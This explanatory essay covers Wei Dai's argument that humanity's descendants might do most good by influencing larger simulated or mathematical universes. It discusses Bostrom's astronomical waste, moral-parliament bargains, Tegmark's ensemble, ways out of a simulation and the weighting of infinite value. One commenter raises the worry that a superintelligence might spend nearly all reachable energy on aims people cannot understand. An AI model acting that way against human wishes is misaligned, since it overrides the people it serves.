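# Wei Dai's "Beyond Astronomical Waste" and influence over larger universes

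## From Bostrom's astronomical waste to Dai's argument

In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Wei Dai (2018) argued that the best use of our universe's resources may be to influence other universes that can support far more computation than ours. If that is possible, Dai wrote, it might be worth much more than filling our own universe with good lives.

Dai is a computer engineer who writes about decision theory and ethics on LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in artificial intelligence. Dai posted *Beyond Astronomical Waste* there on 7 June 2018 and later copied it to the Effective Altruism Forum, explaining that it was partly for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good and then do it. Many of them already thought that the far future matters enormously, often because of an argument that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003.

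### Bostrom's argument

Astronomical waste is Bostrom's name for the value we lose while the resources of the reachable universe go unused. Stars radiate energy into empty space, where nobody can recover it. An advanced civilisation could have used that energy to run minds that lived worthwhile lives.

Bostrom estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own. It has about 10^13 stars. With advanced technology, the resources around each star might support 10^42 computing operations per second, or 10^55 for the whole supercluster. A human brain performs about 10^17 or fewer, so the supercluster could run 10^38 minds at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10^38 lives, or roughly 10^29 per second. For readers who doubt that a computer could run a human mind, Bostrom also gives a conservative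 count of ten billion biological people per star, which still puts the loss at more than 10^13 lives per second.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters more than speed, even though these numbers seem to call for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do today would probably change the date of settlement by years or decades at most. A catastrophe that destroys humanity, or permanently cripples its prospects, forfeits the whole future. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. According to LessWrong's *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom calls this priority "maxipok", or maximising the probability of an OK outcome.

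The argument is strongest for total utilitarians, who hold that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, whether it comes from adding happy lives or improving existing ones. Bostrom pointed out that many other views lead to the same conclusion, provided that they add up value across people and do not discount the future too steeply. Someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway also wants safety, but wants technology to arrive soon enough to benefit people now alive.

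### The limit of 10^120 operations

Bostrom's 2003 figures describe a rate of loss, while Dai was interested in the total and how small it might be. In an October 2014 forerunner to the 2018 post, Dai observed that people had until recently thought our universe might support unlimited computation, but that cosmologists' best guess had since become a finite amount, about 10^120 operations.

In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), the physicists Krauss and Starkman derived a limit of this size from the discovery that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. If the acceleration continues, everything beyond a certain distance, the horizon, recedes from us faster than light, and we can never reach it. Krauss and Starkman imagined a civilisation that sends out machines at nearly the speed of light to turn matter into radiation and beam the energy home. The machines can do this from only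 an eighth of the volume inside the horizon, and the expansion of space weakens the returning radiation by another factor of eight on average. That leaves 1/64 of the energy inside the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10^67 joules.

The acceleration also exposes every observer to extremely faint heat radiation. A computer cannot stay colder than this radiation without using energy for cooling. At a temperature T, processing one bit takes at least k_B T ln 2 of energy, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. Dividing the available energy by this minimum gives at most 1.35 × 10^120 bits for the entire future.

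Strictly, then, the figure counts bits processed, so Dai's "operations" is a loose reading of it, though the difference matters little. Krauss and Starkman also considered computers that stay near their fuel and send home only their results. These could do about a sixth as much computing, assuming one operation handles about one bit.

The limit of 10^120 operations is huge by ordinary standards. At Bostrom's rate for a brain, a century of one person's mental life takes about 3 × 10^26 operations, so the limit leaves room for about 10^93 lives. Dai compared it with 3^^^3, which LessWrong writers often use as an example of an unimaginably large number. 3^^3 is 3 to the power 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of 3s that many levels high, each the exponent of the one below. A tower of only four 3s already has more than three trillion digits, while 10^120 has 121.

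### Tom and Eve

The 2014 post describes two imaginary people, Tom and Eve, before anyone knows how large the universe is. Tom is a total utilitarian who gives the distant future almost as much weight as the present. Eve is an egoist who cares mainly about the near term. Both think there is a 50% chance that the universe can support at least 3^^^3 operations and a 50% chance that it can support only 10^120. They agree that Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million, if the universe turns out to be small, and that Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it turns out to be vast.

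Eve's expected gain is easy to work out:

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $100,000 = $450,000

In money, Tom expects to lose the same amount. But Tom wants money only for the good it can do. Let v be the good that a dollar does in the small universe and V the good that it does in the vast one. The deal changes Tom's expected good by

0.5 × 100,000 × V − 0.5 × 1,000,000 × v

and this is positive whenever V is more than ten times v. (The sum assumes that value is linear in money, so that Tom's last dollar does as much good as the first.) Dai had a reason to expect V to be very large. Tom would use the money to raise the chance that the arrival of superhuman intelligence goes well, and a good outcome is worth far more in a universe with far more room. Eve has no such reason to prefer money in one universe over money in the other, so both of them want to sign.

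Real people are rarely pure Toms or Eves. They are unsure which moral theory is right, and Dai adopted a model of that uncertainty called the moral parliament. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) traces the idea to a 2006 suggestion by Bostrom, who then developed it with Toby Ord. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to how probable the person thinks it is. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person acts on the result.

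The parliamentary model is appealing partly because it limits the influence of theories with very high stakes. Its main rival averages the theories' verdicts, weighting each by one's credence in the theory and by how much is at stake under it. Newberry and Ord note that under this method, a theory in which one has almost no credence can determine every decision if its stakes are high enough. A theory with 10^29 lives at stake per second is an obvious candidate, but in a parliament it would get seats only in proportion to one's credence in it.

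However, the delegates may trade votes, which gives rise to Dai's puzzle. Suppose total utilitarianism holds 40 of 100 seats. While the size of the universe is still unknown, the utilitarian delegates can do what Tom did and give up all 40 votes if the universe proves small, in exchange for a few extra votes if it proves vast. If Dai's parliament had existed when unlimited computation seemed a good possibility, the delegates who care most about astronomical waste would have made that trade. The universe would then have proved small, and those who care little about astronomical waste would have taken control.

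No such session took place, and Dai reported still caring about astronomical waste. To apply the imaginary deal to real conduct, Dai used updateless decision theory (UDT), which Dai had proposed earlier. Under UDT, an agent follows the policy that looked best before the agent learned which situation it is in. From that earlier standpoint, trading is a better policy for all the delegates than not trading. UDT therefore seems to require Dai to carry out Tom's side of the bargain and stop caring about the "relatively small" amount of waste possible here.

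Dai put this as a question and did not endorse the answer. Dai also asked whether the delegates should start making such deals now, while cosmology is still uncertain, even if deals that nobody made in the past have no force. Dai returned to the idea in a 2026 discussion of Bostrom's numbers, describing often reading bad news and thinking, "at least we're not in a much bigger/richer universe!"

In theory, agents in different places can make similar bargains. In acausal trade, agents who cannot communicate cooperate, each acting on a prediction of how the other would act in return. Dai's 2018 summary of the earlier argument comes close to this. On that reasoning, a total utilitarian should have traded power in this universe for power in much larger ones, and so should behave as if the trade had happened.

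### Objections to the deal

Some readers of the 2014 post doubted its cosmology, and one thought the universe was almost certainly infinite. Another replied that, either way, the accelerating expansion puts most of the observable universe out of our reach, and we can waste only what we can reach. Krauss and Starkman's limit rests on the same reasoning.

Most of the objections concerned the bargain. One commenter argued that a parliament should never give resources away unconditionally, because better deals make the allocation depend on what people later discover. But the deal between Tom and Eve already depends on a discovery, the size of the universe. Another commenter replied that Eve's delegates want Tom's delegates to have less power in every case, while Tom's delegates will give up power in a short future to have more in an open-ended one. Both groups therefore want a deal that binds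 the parliament if the universe is small.

A different commenter saw no theoretical reason to refuse such deals, assuming one would keep them, but thought the parliament handles time badly. If it meets separately for each decision, it misses trades between present and future votes that every theory's delegates would welcome. If it instead meets once to settle everything, it has to plan for every way one's moral views might later change. The commenter preferred the single meeting but admitted that it makes the model much messier.

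Academic philosophers have run into a similar difficulty, which Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt call the problem of small worlds. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) discusses their example. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She gives equal credence to total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Total utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours giving the money to reduce extinction risk. Common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours giving to the homeless. If the two theories bargain over both choices together, each concedes the choice where it has less at stake, so Jenny lets the two die and funds work to reduce extinction risk. If they bargain over each choice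 separately, neither has anything to trade, and the model can only settle each choice by a coin toss.

Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that the bargaining should cover whatever plans the person can decide on at the time. They do not discuss Dai's puzzle, but their rule seems to bear on it. Someone who already knows that the universe is small can no longer decide on a plan that pays off in a vast one, so a bargain that nobody made would not bind that person. Someone who is still unsure could adopt such a plan today. The rule would thus settle Dai's first question but leave the second open.

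Another reader raised the practical worry that in the vast universe, Eve's side of a person has to make sacrifices for the long term, and people who give up too much comfort may work badly for years. If one side could not have kept its part of the deal, the other owes nothing. This worry has some force against very large sacrifices, but less against the deal Dai described, in which Eve risks $100,000.

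The same reader doubted that UDT was needed. A philanthropist who plans to spend equal sums on short-term and long-term causes should shift money towards the long term on learning that the universe is vast, and towards the short term on learning that it is small. Ordinary updating on new evidence therefore seems to give the same advice that Dai drew from an imaginary deal. Both recommend shifts in the same direction, but of different sizes. For a total utilitarian, room for 10^93 lives still outweighs any short-term cause, so ordinary updating gives the total utilitarian delegates no reason to give up any votes, whereas under the deal they give up all of them.

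When a commenter suggested that the moral parliament might be the wrong model, Dai partly agreed, saying that the puzzle made the model look less convincing. But Dai thought the same problem would arise for other ways of handling moral uncertainty, because of the link between trade and Pareto optimality. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no available alternative is better for at least one party and worse for none. Tom and Eve both expect to gain from their deal, as do the delegates who represent them. A rule against trading would therefore leave a person choosing an option that every one of their moral theories ranks below another available option. Allowing trade brings back the unwelcome conclusion about astronomical waste. Dai also considered the more drastic possibility that there is no fact about how one should act under moral uncertainty, since an ideal version of oneself would already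 have resolved it.

The puzzle came up again after *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022) explored a model in which moral theories bargain over a person's resources. Dai restated it in the comments, and one reply proposed that a person should honour only the contracts that the theories would have made earlier if they had then had today's evidence. Tom's delegates would never have signed if they had known that the universe is small, so they owe nothing. This repair frees people from what the reply called the "dead hand" of past evidence, but it also means that no theory could ever collect on a bet about an unsettled fact. The theories would therefore lose the gains from trade that Dai's point about Pareto optimality was meant to protect.

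The remaining question is whether to follow UDT itself. When asked in the 2014 thread what counted against following it here, one commenter gave no specific argument, saying only that the conclusion is counterintuitive and that UDT may be wrong. The commenter added that nobody yet knew what the theory's mathematics implies for beings like humans.

### The 2018 argument

The 2018 post is for people who are not persuaded by the 2014 argument. Dai suggested that total utilitarians who do not accept that an imaginary deal has settled the matter should next look for sources of value greater than all the good lives our universe could hold. The new argument does not depend on anyone honouring that deal. Dai did not number its steps, but they are roughly as follows.

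1. Total utilitarians, and people who give total utilitarianism some weight, should count the good that they can do in other universes as well as in this one.
2. Universes with far more computational resources than ours exist. This follows from, for example, the physicist Max Tegmark's ultimate ensemble, the hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists as a universe.
3. Some of these larger universes contain simulations of ours, or contain other things that depend on what we decide.
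4. Our decisions can therefore affect what happens in some of them. We might, for instance, leave a simulation for the base universe, the one that is not itself a simulation.
5. The value at stake there may be much greater than the value of filling our own universe with good lives.
6. A superintelligence descended from us could judge whether the attempt is wise. If it is, the superintelligence could spend part of our universe's resources on finding such universes and working out how best to influence them.
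7. So influencing larger universes may be the best use of what we have, and people today should protect and improve our civilisation's ability to get such questions right.

Dai called it likely that many simulations of our universe exist and that we could leave some of them, but only under an assumption such as Tegmark's. The post gives no independent argument for that assumption.

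## How our choices could affect a larger universe

### Why larger universes would contain ours

Tegmark first made the case for the ultimate ensemble in *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?*, written in 1996. Its single postulate is that whatever exists mathematically also exists physically. The ensemble therefore includes every mathematical structure that is self-consistent. A mathematical structure is a set of abstract entities with relations between them. For example, 0 and 1 form a very small structure when combined with a rule for adding them in which 1 + 1 makes 0. Renaming the two entities "even" and "odd" doesn't change the structure, because only the relations matter. Some structures are complex enough to have self-aware parts, and to those parts their world seems physically real. According to Tegmark, we are such parts.

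Tegmark's *The Mathematical Universe* (2007) gives a fuller argument. It assumes, as many physicists do, that there is a reality independent of human beings. A complete description of that reality would have to make sense to aliens or computers that share none of our concepts, so it could not rely on words like "particle". Without such words, the description contains only entities and the relations between them, which is what a mathematical structure is. Tegmark concludes that our universe is a mathematical structure. It would then be odd if this structure existed physically and others did not, and the simplest answer is that they all do.

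The step from "mathematics describes the universe completely" to "the universe is mathematics" is open to doubt. Someone could hold that the universe is made of something that mathematics describes perfectly but that also has further properties. Tegmark rejects this view because those properties would have no observable effects. The hypothesis is also hard to test. *And the math will set you free* (2015) argues that it predicts only that our universe is complex enough to simulate intelligences like us, and *The sounds of science* (2024) calls the full ensemble "far removed from normal science".

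If the ensemble exists, however, it is easy to see why Dai expects larger universes to contain ours. Our universe seems to lack the storage and the time for unlimited computation, but many other structures have no such limit. A running computer is itself a simple kind of structure, a rule that turns one very long number into another, over and over. So the ensemble already includes every possible simulation. Tegmark also thinks it plausible that quite a short program could simulate our universe, since physicists can write down candidates for its laws and its initial state in a few pages. (He mentions one author who argues that no digital computer could ever simulate a self-aware being, which would block this part of Dai's argument.)

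A vast universe might run a short program by accident. For example, a process that works through all possible programs, running a step of one and then a step of the next, would eventually reach the program for our universe. Dai calls cases like this "natural" simulations, in which a very large universe contains a simulation of ours that nobody intended.

Our choices could affect other universes in Tegmark's ensemble even though nothing travels between them. A universe that simulates ours contains a copy of each of us, and the copy decides as we do because it goes through the same reasoning. Dai advises us to think of ourselves as all of our copies and to choose for all of them at once. The copies' actions can then have ordinary physical effects in the universe that contains the computer running them.

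### Ways out of a simulation

*Beyond Astronomical Waste* lists four ways simulated people might leave for the universe outside. One is to exploit a flaw in the software or hardware that runs the simulation. They would need to find such a flaw from the inside and have some way to use it to act outside. This is the only one of the four that could work in a natural simulation, where there is nobody to persuade.

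The other three depend on whoever runs the simulation. The simulated people might exploit a flaw in the simulators' psychology, which requires the simulators to be open to manipulation and to watch the simulation, or at least read its results. The simulators might instead let people out for moral reasons, if they care about the beings they simulate and have room for them. Or they might have a use for the people inside, such as talking to them or playing with them. Dai cites an example of this kind from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, but notes that it would only get us into another universe similar to this one.

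Dai gives no probabilities for these examples, which are meant to show that leaving is possible in at least some of the many simulations the ensemble would contain.

### Influence without a simulation

Our decisions could also affect a larger universe where nobody simulates us step by step. Dai's more exotic example involves a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that can determine whether any given program eventually stops. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this for all programs. Suppose someone in a universe with such a device describes a program that would compute our history and stop if our descendants ever did a certain thing, then asks the oracle whether the program stops. The answer depends on what our descendants choose, even though nobody has run the program. If the person acts on the answer, our descendants have influenced that universe.

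One commenter objected that Tegmark's hypothesis does not imply that halting oracles exist, and that under an extension of it, the Computable Universe Hypothesis, they do not. Dai replied that the disagreement was partly about names. Dai had used "Mathematical Universe Hypothesis" to mean the ultimate ensemble, as Wikipedia did, but Tegmark now uses it to mean that our own reality is a mathematical structure. Dai agreed that our universe need not contain a halting oracle, but maintained that some universes in the full ensemble do.

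It is still an open question which ensemble is the right one. Tegmark sets out a range of possibilities for which structures are real: none, only finite ones, only those whose relations a computer could always work out in a finite number of steps, or broader classes that include uncomputable ones. He suspects that only computable structures are real, because it is unclear whether the others are well defined. If he is right, no universe with a halting oracle exists. But he admits that nearly every successful theory in physics breaks this rule, because these theories use real numbers, most of which have infinitely many digits. The restriction would remove little from Dai's argument except the oracles, because computable structures can still be far larger than our universe, and even finite ones have no maximum size.

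In Dai's other example, which doesn't require an oracle, very intelligent beings might predict our decisions by reasoning about us, much as a person can see that a chess position is lost without playing out every game. Andrew Critch, who has proved theorems relevant to acausal trade, has explained why reasoning may work better than simulation when two parties try to predict each other. If civilisations A and B simulate each other, A's simulation of B must include B's simulation of A, and so on without end. Critch points out that each side can instead write an argument or formal proof about the other, which avoids the regress and takes much less computation.

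One of his tools is a short result called Payor's Lemma. Let x be the statement "both civilisations cooperate", and write □x for "x is provable". Suppose each civilisation's policy is to cooperate if it can prove that provable cooperation would lead to actual cooperation. The proof that they cooperate takes six lines:

1. x → (□x → x), which is true by logic alone.
2. □x → □(□x → x), because line 1 is provable.
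3. □(□x → x) → x, which is the policy.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because line 4 is now proved.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Neither side has simulated the other, but the proof assumes that both policies are known exactly, and human beings have no policy written in logic. A commenter on Critch's post said that without simulations, a civilisation may be able to cooperate only with those it can prove enough about, which may be few. The lemma therefore shows that prediction by proof is possible in principle, but not how much a distant mind could prove about us. Acausal trade, which Dai counts as another way to influence larger universes, relies on the same kind of prediction.

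### The search

Dai leaves the search for larger universes to a superintelligence descended from us, and does not suggest that people try any of this now. The superintelligence could search without travelling because these universes are mathematical objects. Tegmark remarks that an infinitely intelligent mathematician could in principle derive every property of every universe in the ensemble, including what its inhabitants experience. Our descendants would be limited to about 10^120 operations, too few to simulate a much larger universe in full, so they would have to rely on general reasoning about which kinds of universe contain us and what the inhabitants do with the results.

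One commenter expected the philosophical and astronomical calculations to take little energy, at least at first, and thought most people would not mind giving up the energy of one unused star for them. The commenter worried more that the superintelligence might then announce that it would, for reasons beyond human understanding, use 99.99% of the energy in every reachable galaxy on something that looked like senseless waste.

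### Bostrom's simulation argument and the layers above us

Bostrom, whose estimate of astronomical waste was Dai's starting point, also argued that we may be living in a simulation. Harris's *Summary* of a paper by Teruji Thomas gives the basic idea. If people in the future run millions of simulations of the 21st century, the simulated people will see just what we see. If they far outnumber unsimulated people, we are probably simulated too. The conclusion fails if almost all civilisations die out before they can run such simulations, or if those that survive run hardly any.

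Bostrom's simulators are our descendants, or people much like them, presumably living later in a universe like ours. Dai is interested in simulators with far more computing power than our universe allows, and in the value we might create by reaching them. Bostrom's argument is about how likely we are to be simulated, so it depends on simulated people outnumbering unsimulated people, whereas Dai's requires only that larger universes contain some copies of us and that enough is at stake there.

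A commenter on the 2018 post pointed out that if civilisations like ours run many simulations of their past, then almost all copies of our world are inside worlds like ours, which may in turn be inside others. A very rich universe might contain them all, but we would have to get through many layers of simulation to reach it. The value at stake would be much the same, but much harder to obtain.

Dai replied that we do not have to pick one place in this hierarchy. Some copies of our world run directly in a much richer universe, while others are nested under many layers of worlds like ours. We choose for all of them, so we can act for the sake of the direct copies and ignore the rest. More nested copies do not reduce what the direct ones can achieve.

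Dai later conceded that nested copies do increase the resources needed to influence richer universes. Suppose that ten copies of our world run directly in richer universes and a million are nested. If our policy is to use the energy of a galaxy on influencing richer universes, all 1,000,010 copies use it, but only the ten direct copies can get anything in return. Dai's solution was for a superintelligence to wait. Simulations run in worlds like ours presumably cover mainly the historically interesting periods, so it could hold off until our history was no longer interesting enough to be simulated often. A larger share of the copies still running would then be direct ones.

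The commenter agreed, but had been thinking of escaping a simulation or signalling to the people running it, which is simpler than influence through all of one's copies. The commenter still expected anyone who escaped to arrive in a world like ours. Dai's reply therefore works better for a policy that covers every copy than for a person who hopes to end up in a richer world.

### How much simulated copies matter

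In 2010, eight years before the 2018 post, Dai argued that people should not assign probabilities to being a particular copy of themselves, and should make decisions for all their copies. Dai added that, depending on a person's preferences, the copy living in the real 2010 might have by far the most important effects, and the person could then act mostly as if it were the only copy.

Fifteen years later, in about 2025, Dai observed that this view seemed to have become conventional wisdom on LessWrong, and revised it. Dai now considered influence through simulated copies about as important as influence through copies in base universes. There were four reasons:

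- There are probably universes with vastly more computing power than ours, and so more simulations containing Dai than Dai had thought.
- Simulators may have many motives besides interest in their ancestors, including acausal trade, curiosity about aliens, collecting philosophical ideas, entertainment and altruism.
- Dai had been lucky in life in ways that seem more likely in a simulation.
- Our civilisation is doing badly. It looks more likely than it did in 2010 that we will go through the transition to advanced AI without the main decision-makers paying attention to important philosophical and strategic ideas, which makes attempts to influence base reality less valuable.

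*Our Reality*, a forum post from April 2025, illustrates how different a simulator's motives might be. It imagines a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips and expects to meet other superintelligences from elsewhere in the universe. To estimate what the others will want, and how much of its resources to put into weapons, the paperclip maker simulates the kinds of evolved species that might build such superintelligences. It would have a reason to simulate our period many times without having any obvious reason to be kind to us.

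Some of Dai's reasons are weaker than others. Personal luck is weak evidence that we are simulated, since some people will be lucky in any world. Treating it as evidence is also hard to reconcile with the 2010 advice against assigning probabilities to being a particular copy. The point about our civilisation is not evidence that we are simulated, but it can still make our simulated copies count for relatively more in our decisions, because it lowers the value of what our unsimulated copies are likely to achieve.

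A reader asked what had convinced Dai of the claim about richer universes and how anyone could decide which ones to include. The reader's intuition was that if some universes can do more than any ordinary computer, we are almost surely inside a process that runs every program, somewhere in the most powerful universes. Allowing such universes also makes it very hard to reason about our place among them. Dai had a similar intuition, agreed about the difficulty, and called the view just a best guess. Its practical effect has been modest. Dai now also writes for possible simulators, hoping that some will find the ideas useful even if people here ignore them.

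### Short-lived simulations and the near term

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, drew a different conclusion from simulated copies in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016). Most simulations of our period are probably short, because a computer that could run one long simulation could run a great many short ones instead. A short simulation ends before the far future, so efforts to improve that future have no effect there. Efforts to help present-day people or animals succeed in every copy that lasts a few decades and simulates those people or animals in detail.

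In his example, a person who wants to reduce insect suffering could replace lawns with gravel, so that fewer insects live there, or spread the idea that it is wrong to run detailed simulations of ecosystems. Replacing lawns helps soon, while spreading the idea helps only if an advanced civilisation later takes notice of it.

Tomasik compared the two kinds of effort with a formula. Let E be the amount of experience on Earth over the next century or two, and N the amount that an average civilisation's computers will eventually generate. T is how much more it matters to affect a unit of that later experience, D is a discount for how hard the far future is to influence, and F is the share of N that goes into detailed simulations of planets about to colonise space. For each unsimulated Earth there are then about F × N/E simulated ones. Long-term work is worth N × T × D, but only on the unsimulated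 Earth. Short-term work is worth E on every Earth. Dividing the first total by the second gives

L/S = T × D / (E/N + F)

where L is the value of long-term work and S that of short-term work.

Tomasik guessed that T is 10^4, because a small part of future experience might be extremely intense. He set D at 10^-3, since it is hard to know whether an action will help in the long run and later generations may undo it. He chose 10^-6 for F. E/N is tiny, perhaps below 10^-30, so it hardly affects the result. By these estimates, long-term work is about ten million times better than short-term work. Without simulations, F would be zero and the ratio would be at least 10^31. Simulations therefore reduce the advantage of long-term work by at least 24 orders of magnitude but do not reverse it.

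The result depends heavily on F, which Tomasik said could be close to 1 or below 10^-15. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought F should be much smaller than Tomasik's guess. If F were 10^-15, long-term work would be 10^16 times better. A larger universe does not remove the problem by itself, because the ratio can never exceed T × D / F, however large N becomes. Tomasik also considered a base universe with unlimited computing power, whose inhabitants might simulate every possible history of a universe like ours from beginning to end. He argued that civilisations inside those long simulations would run short ones of their own, and that most of our copies would be in the short ones.

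Tomasik's formula assumes that nothing done inside a short simulation matters after it ends, and Dai's routes are possible exceptions. Tomasik discussed one of them, that we might teach our simulators something useful, and found it weak. Simulators who wanted to learn about the universe would do better to use artificial intelligence than to simulate worlds of primates, since few primates do research. One simulation among very many would also add little to what they know. And their values might be opposed to ours, in which case we should not want to help them. These objections count against Dai's hope of interesting simulators in philosophical ideas, but much less against escape through a flaw in the computer or release by simulators who care about us.

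## How much more a larger universe could be worth

Influencing a larger universe is worthwhile only if far more is at stake there than here. Tegmark's ensemble includes universes with room for 3^^^3 happy lives, but a total utilitarian need not value these universes in proportion to their size. Dai debated this in the comments on *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, mostly with one critic.

### Bounded and unbounded value

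An early commenter doubted that the gain could be so large. If there is a natural way to weight observers across all of mathematics, our share of the total weight may be much more than 1/3^^^3, which would limit how much a total utilitarian can gain. Even without such a weighting, the commenter was unsure that value grows in proportion to numbers that big.

In reply, Dai divided total utilitarianism into two kinds. Bounded versions cap total value, for example by giving each universe a share of a fixed amount of concern. Under unbounded versions, adding happy lives increases total value without limit. Dai thought that larger universes could be worth several orders of magnitude more than ours even under a bounded version, unless the cap is particularly low. Unbounded versions would very likely favour trying to influence larger universes too, but Dai admitted it is unclear how they could work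 formally. The commenter accepted a gain of several orders of magnitude and objected only to 3^^^3.

Infinity is one reason unbounded value is hard to make precise. Bostrom explained in *Infinite Ethics* (2011) that a world with infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones contains infinite amounts of both good and bad. Any person can add or remove only a finite amount, which leaves both totals unchanged. If we judge actions by their effect on the totals, preventing a genocide is no better than causing one. The problem remains even if we doubt that the world is infinite, because a small probability of an infinite world makes the expected totals infinite whatever we do. Tegmark's ensemble is infinite, so Dai's argument has this problem too.

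One repair is to compare worlds part by part. Suppose an immortal person could have either of two lives, with these amounts of well-being on successive days:

A: 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, …

B: 1, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, …

B is better on the second day, but A has the higher total over any set of three or more days, so A is better overall. The method fails for another pair:

C: 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, …

D: 4, 0, 4, 0, 4, 0, …

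C and D are each better than the other on infinitely many days. C looks better because it gains 5 units every two days and D gains only 4, but that comparison requires the days to have a natural order. Bostrom reports a suggestion by the philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan that regions of space and time have such an order, while people arguably do not. The universes in Tegmark's ensemble share no space or time, so it is hard to see what order we could use to compare what happens across them. Bostrom concludes that the available repairs work only partly and have severe side effects.

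Unbounded value also causes trouble when every outcome is finite, as *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) proves. Suppose there is an endless series of outcomes A0, A1, A2 and so on. Each is so much better than the last that a coin toss between the next outcome and A0 is better than having the current outcome for certain. Now consider this lottery, in which the fractions are probabilities:

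L = 1/2 A0 + 1/4 A1 + 1/8 A2 + 1/16 A3 + …

If we replace every prize in L with the coin toss that is better than it, each replacement is an improvement, so the new lottery should be better than L. But the new chance of A1 is half of 1/2, that of A2 is half of 1/4, and so on, with the remaining 1/2 going to A0. These are the same chances as in L, so L is better than itself.

Some commenters replied that unbounded value is harmless if extremely good outcomes are unlikely enough, or if we reject lotteries with infinitely many prizes. The post's author answered that our real uncertainty about the universe already creates the problem. There may be a 5% chance that civilisations can compute using almost no energy and so last vastly longer than expected, and a 20% chance that space extends far beyond what we can reach and is full of civilisations like ours. Each possibility multiplies the number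 of happy lives by much more than it reduces the probability, and the possibilities can be combined. Someone who prioritises the largest possible universe can therefore always find a larger one.

The author tentatively concluded that we should weigh possible universes by how probable they are, without giving larger ones extra weight for their size. Within any one universe, a larger flourishing population would still be better. This way of weighing universes would remove much of the advantage Dai sees in larger ones. Another commenter was not convinced, partly because they thought regions we cannot reach should not affect our decisions. Dai can't rely on that reason, since the 2018 argument is that we can influence universes we will never reach.

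### Weighting universes by simplicity

A caring-measure weights each universe, or each region of a universe, by how much one cares about it. A reader of the 2018 thread expected our share of all mathematical structures to be zero. The commenter who had raised the idea suggested a weighting based on algorithmic probability, which favours things with short descriptions.

If you feed random bits to a computer, the chance of producing a particular program of n bits is 2^−n, so a universe that such a program could generate would get about that much weight. If the shortest program for our universe had 1,000 bits (an invented figure), our universe's weight would be about 10^−301, which is tiny but still vastly more than 1/3^^^3. All the weights add up to at most 1, so everything else could matter at most about 10^301 times as much as our universe. A much larger universe with an equally short program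 would get the same weight as ours.

Dai's main critic therefore saw no reason for a caring-measure to give larger universes an overwhelming share. The critic also found it strange to simply cap the number of people who count, and thought this view might deserve a seat in the moral parliament but was unlikely to be the main reason anyone cares about astronomical waste.

Dai replied that under a caring-measure, a universe's value depends on how densely it is filled with valuable things. Suppose we spread our universe's weight evenly over all its regions of space and time. With only 10^120 operations, more than 99% of those regions will never contain anything of value, so their weight is wasted. A universe with far more computation could fill much more of its space and time.

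The critic agreed, but pointed out that many caring-measures do not depend on location. A sparse universe like ours has almost no value under the measures that do, so if we average over many measures, nearly all of its value comes from those that don't. Larger universes might then be worth more than ours by a modest factor, and this factor gets closer to 1 as we consider a wider range of measures.

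Dai preferred a moral parliament to averaging across the ways of distributing caring-measure. Each way could have delegates in proportion to its ethical plausibility. A substantial coalition of delegates would then consider larger universes orders of magnitude more valuable than ours.

### Dai's test case and the two envelopes

To test this, Dai imagined even odds that our universe supports either 10^120 operations or 10^(10^120), with no way to influence any other universe. Dai asked whether a large coalition of total utilitarian delegates would be at least 100 times happier to learn that the larger figure is right, and would bet accordingly. Dai estimated that this coalition would include more than 80% of the delegates who care about astronomical waste, while the critic said 50% or 60%.

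These estimates are fairly close, and Dai and the critic mainly disagreed about what follows from them. The critic thought Dai was making a mistake related to the two envelopes problem, in which one of two sealed envelopes holds twice as much money as the other. If you call the amount in your envelope 1, the other holds 2 or 1/2 with equal probability, for an average of 1.25, so you seem to gain by switching. But someone holding the other envelope could reason the same way. The mistake comes from treating the contents of one envelope as a fixed unit.

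The critic gave no worked example, but invented numbers show how the same thing can happen with universes. Suppose you give 80% credence to views on which the large universe is worth 100 times as much as the small one, and 20% to views on which they are worth the same. If you fix the value of the small universe at 1, the average value of the large one is

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 1 = 80.2

If you instead fix the large universe at 1, the small one is worth 1/100 on the first set of views and 1 on the second, and its average value is

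0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.208

The large universe is then worth about 4.8 times as much as the small one (1/0.208). Both calculations use the same credences and differ only in the unit.

Suppose the large universe has a value of 1, and 20% of one's credence goes to views on which the two universes are equally valuable. Even if the small universe is worthless by comparison on the other views, its average value is still 0.2, so the large universe can be worth at most 5 times as much. This may explain why the critic later used a ratio of 5 as an example. Dai did not understand where the number came from or why it should replace 100.

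Neither unit is obviously right, because the choice depends on how to compare value across moral views. A parliament can avoid taking an average, but it still has to decide how much influence each view gets. Another commenter raised this problem with an extreme case, "exponential total utilitarianism", which multiplies total well-being by the exponential of the population. Hardly anyone would find this view plausible, but as the population grows, the values it assigns eventually far exceed those of every other view. The commenter therefore wanted to normalise moral theories, which means putting their values on a common scale before combining them.

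The commenter's method divides each theory's values by the most one could expect to achieve by pursuing that theory alone. Under this method, a theory with little credence stays unimportant however many people count under it. Dai had already assumed some normalisation of this kind, and offered to reword the post to make clear that it addressed only the total utilitarian part of a person's moral uncertainty.

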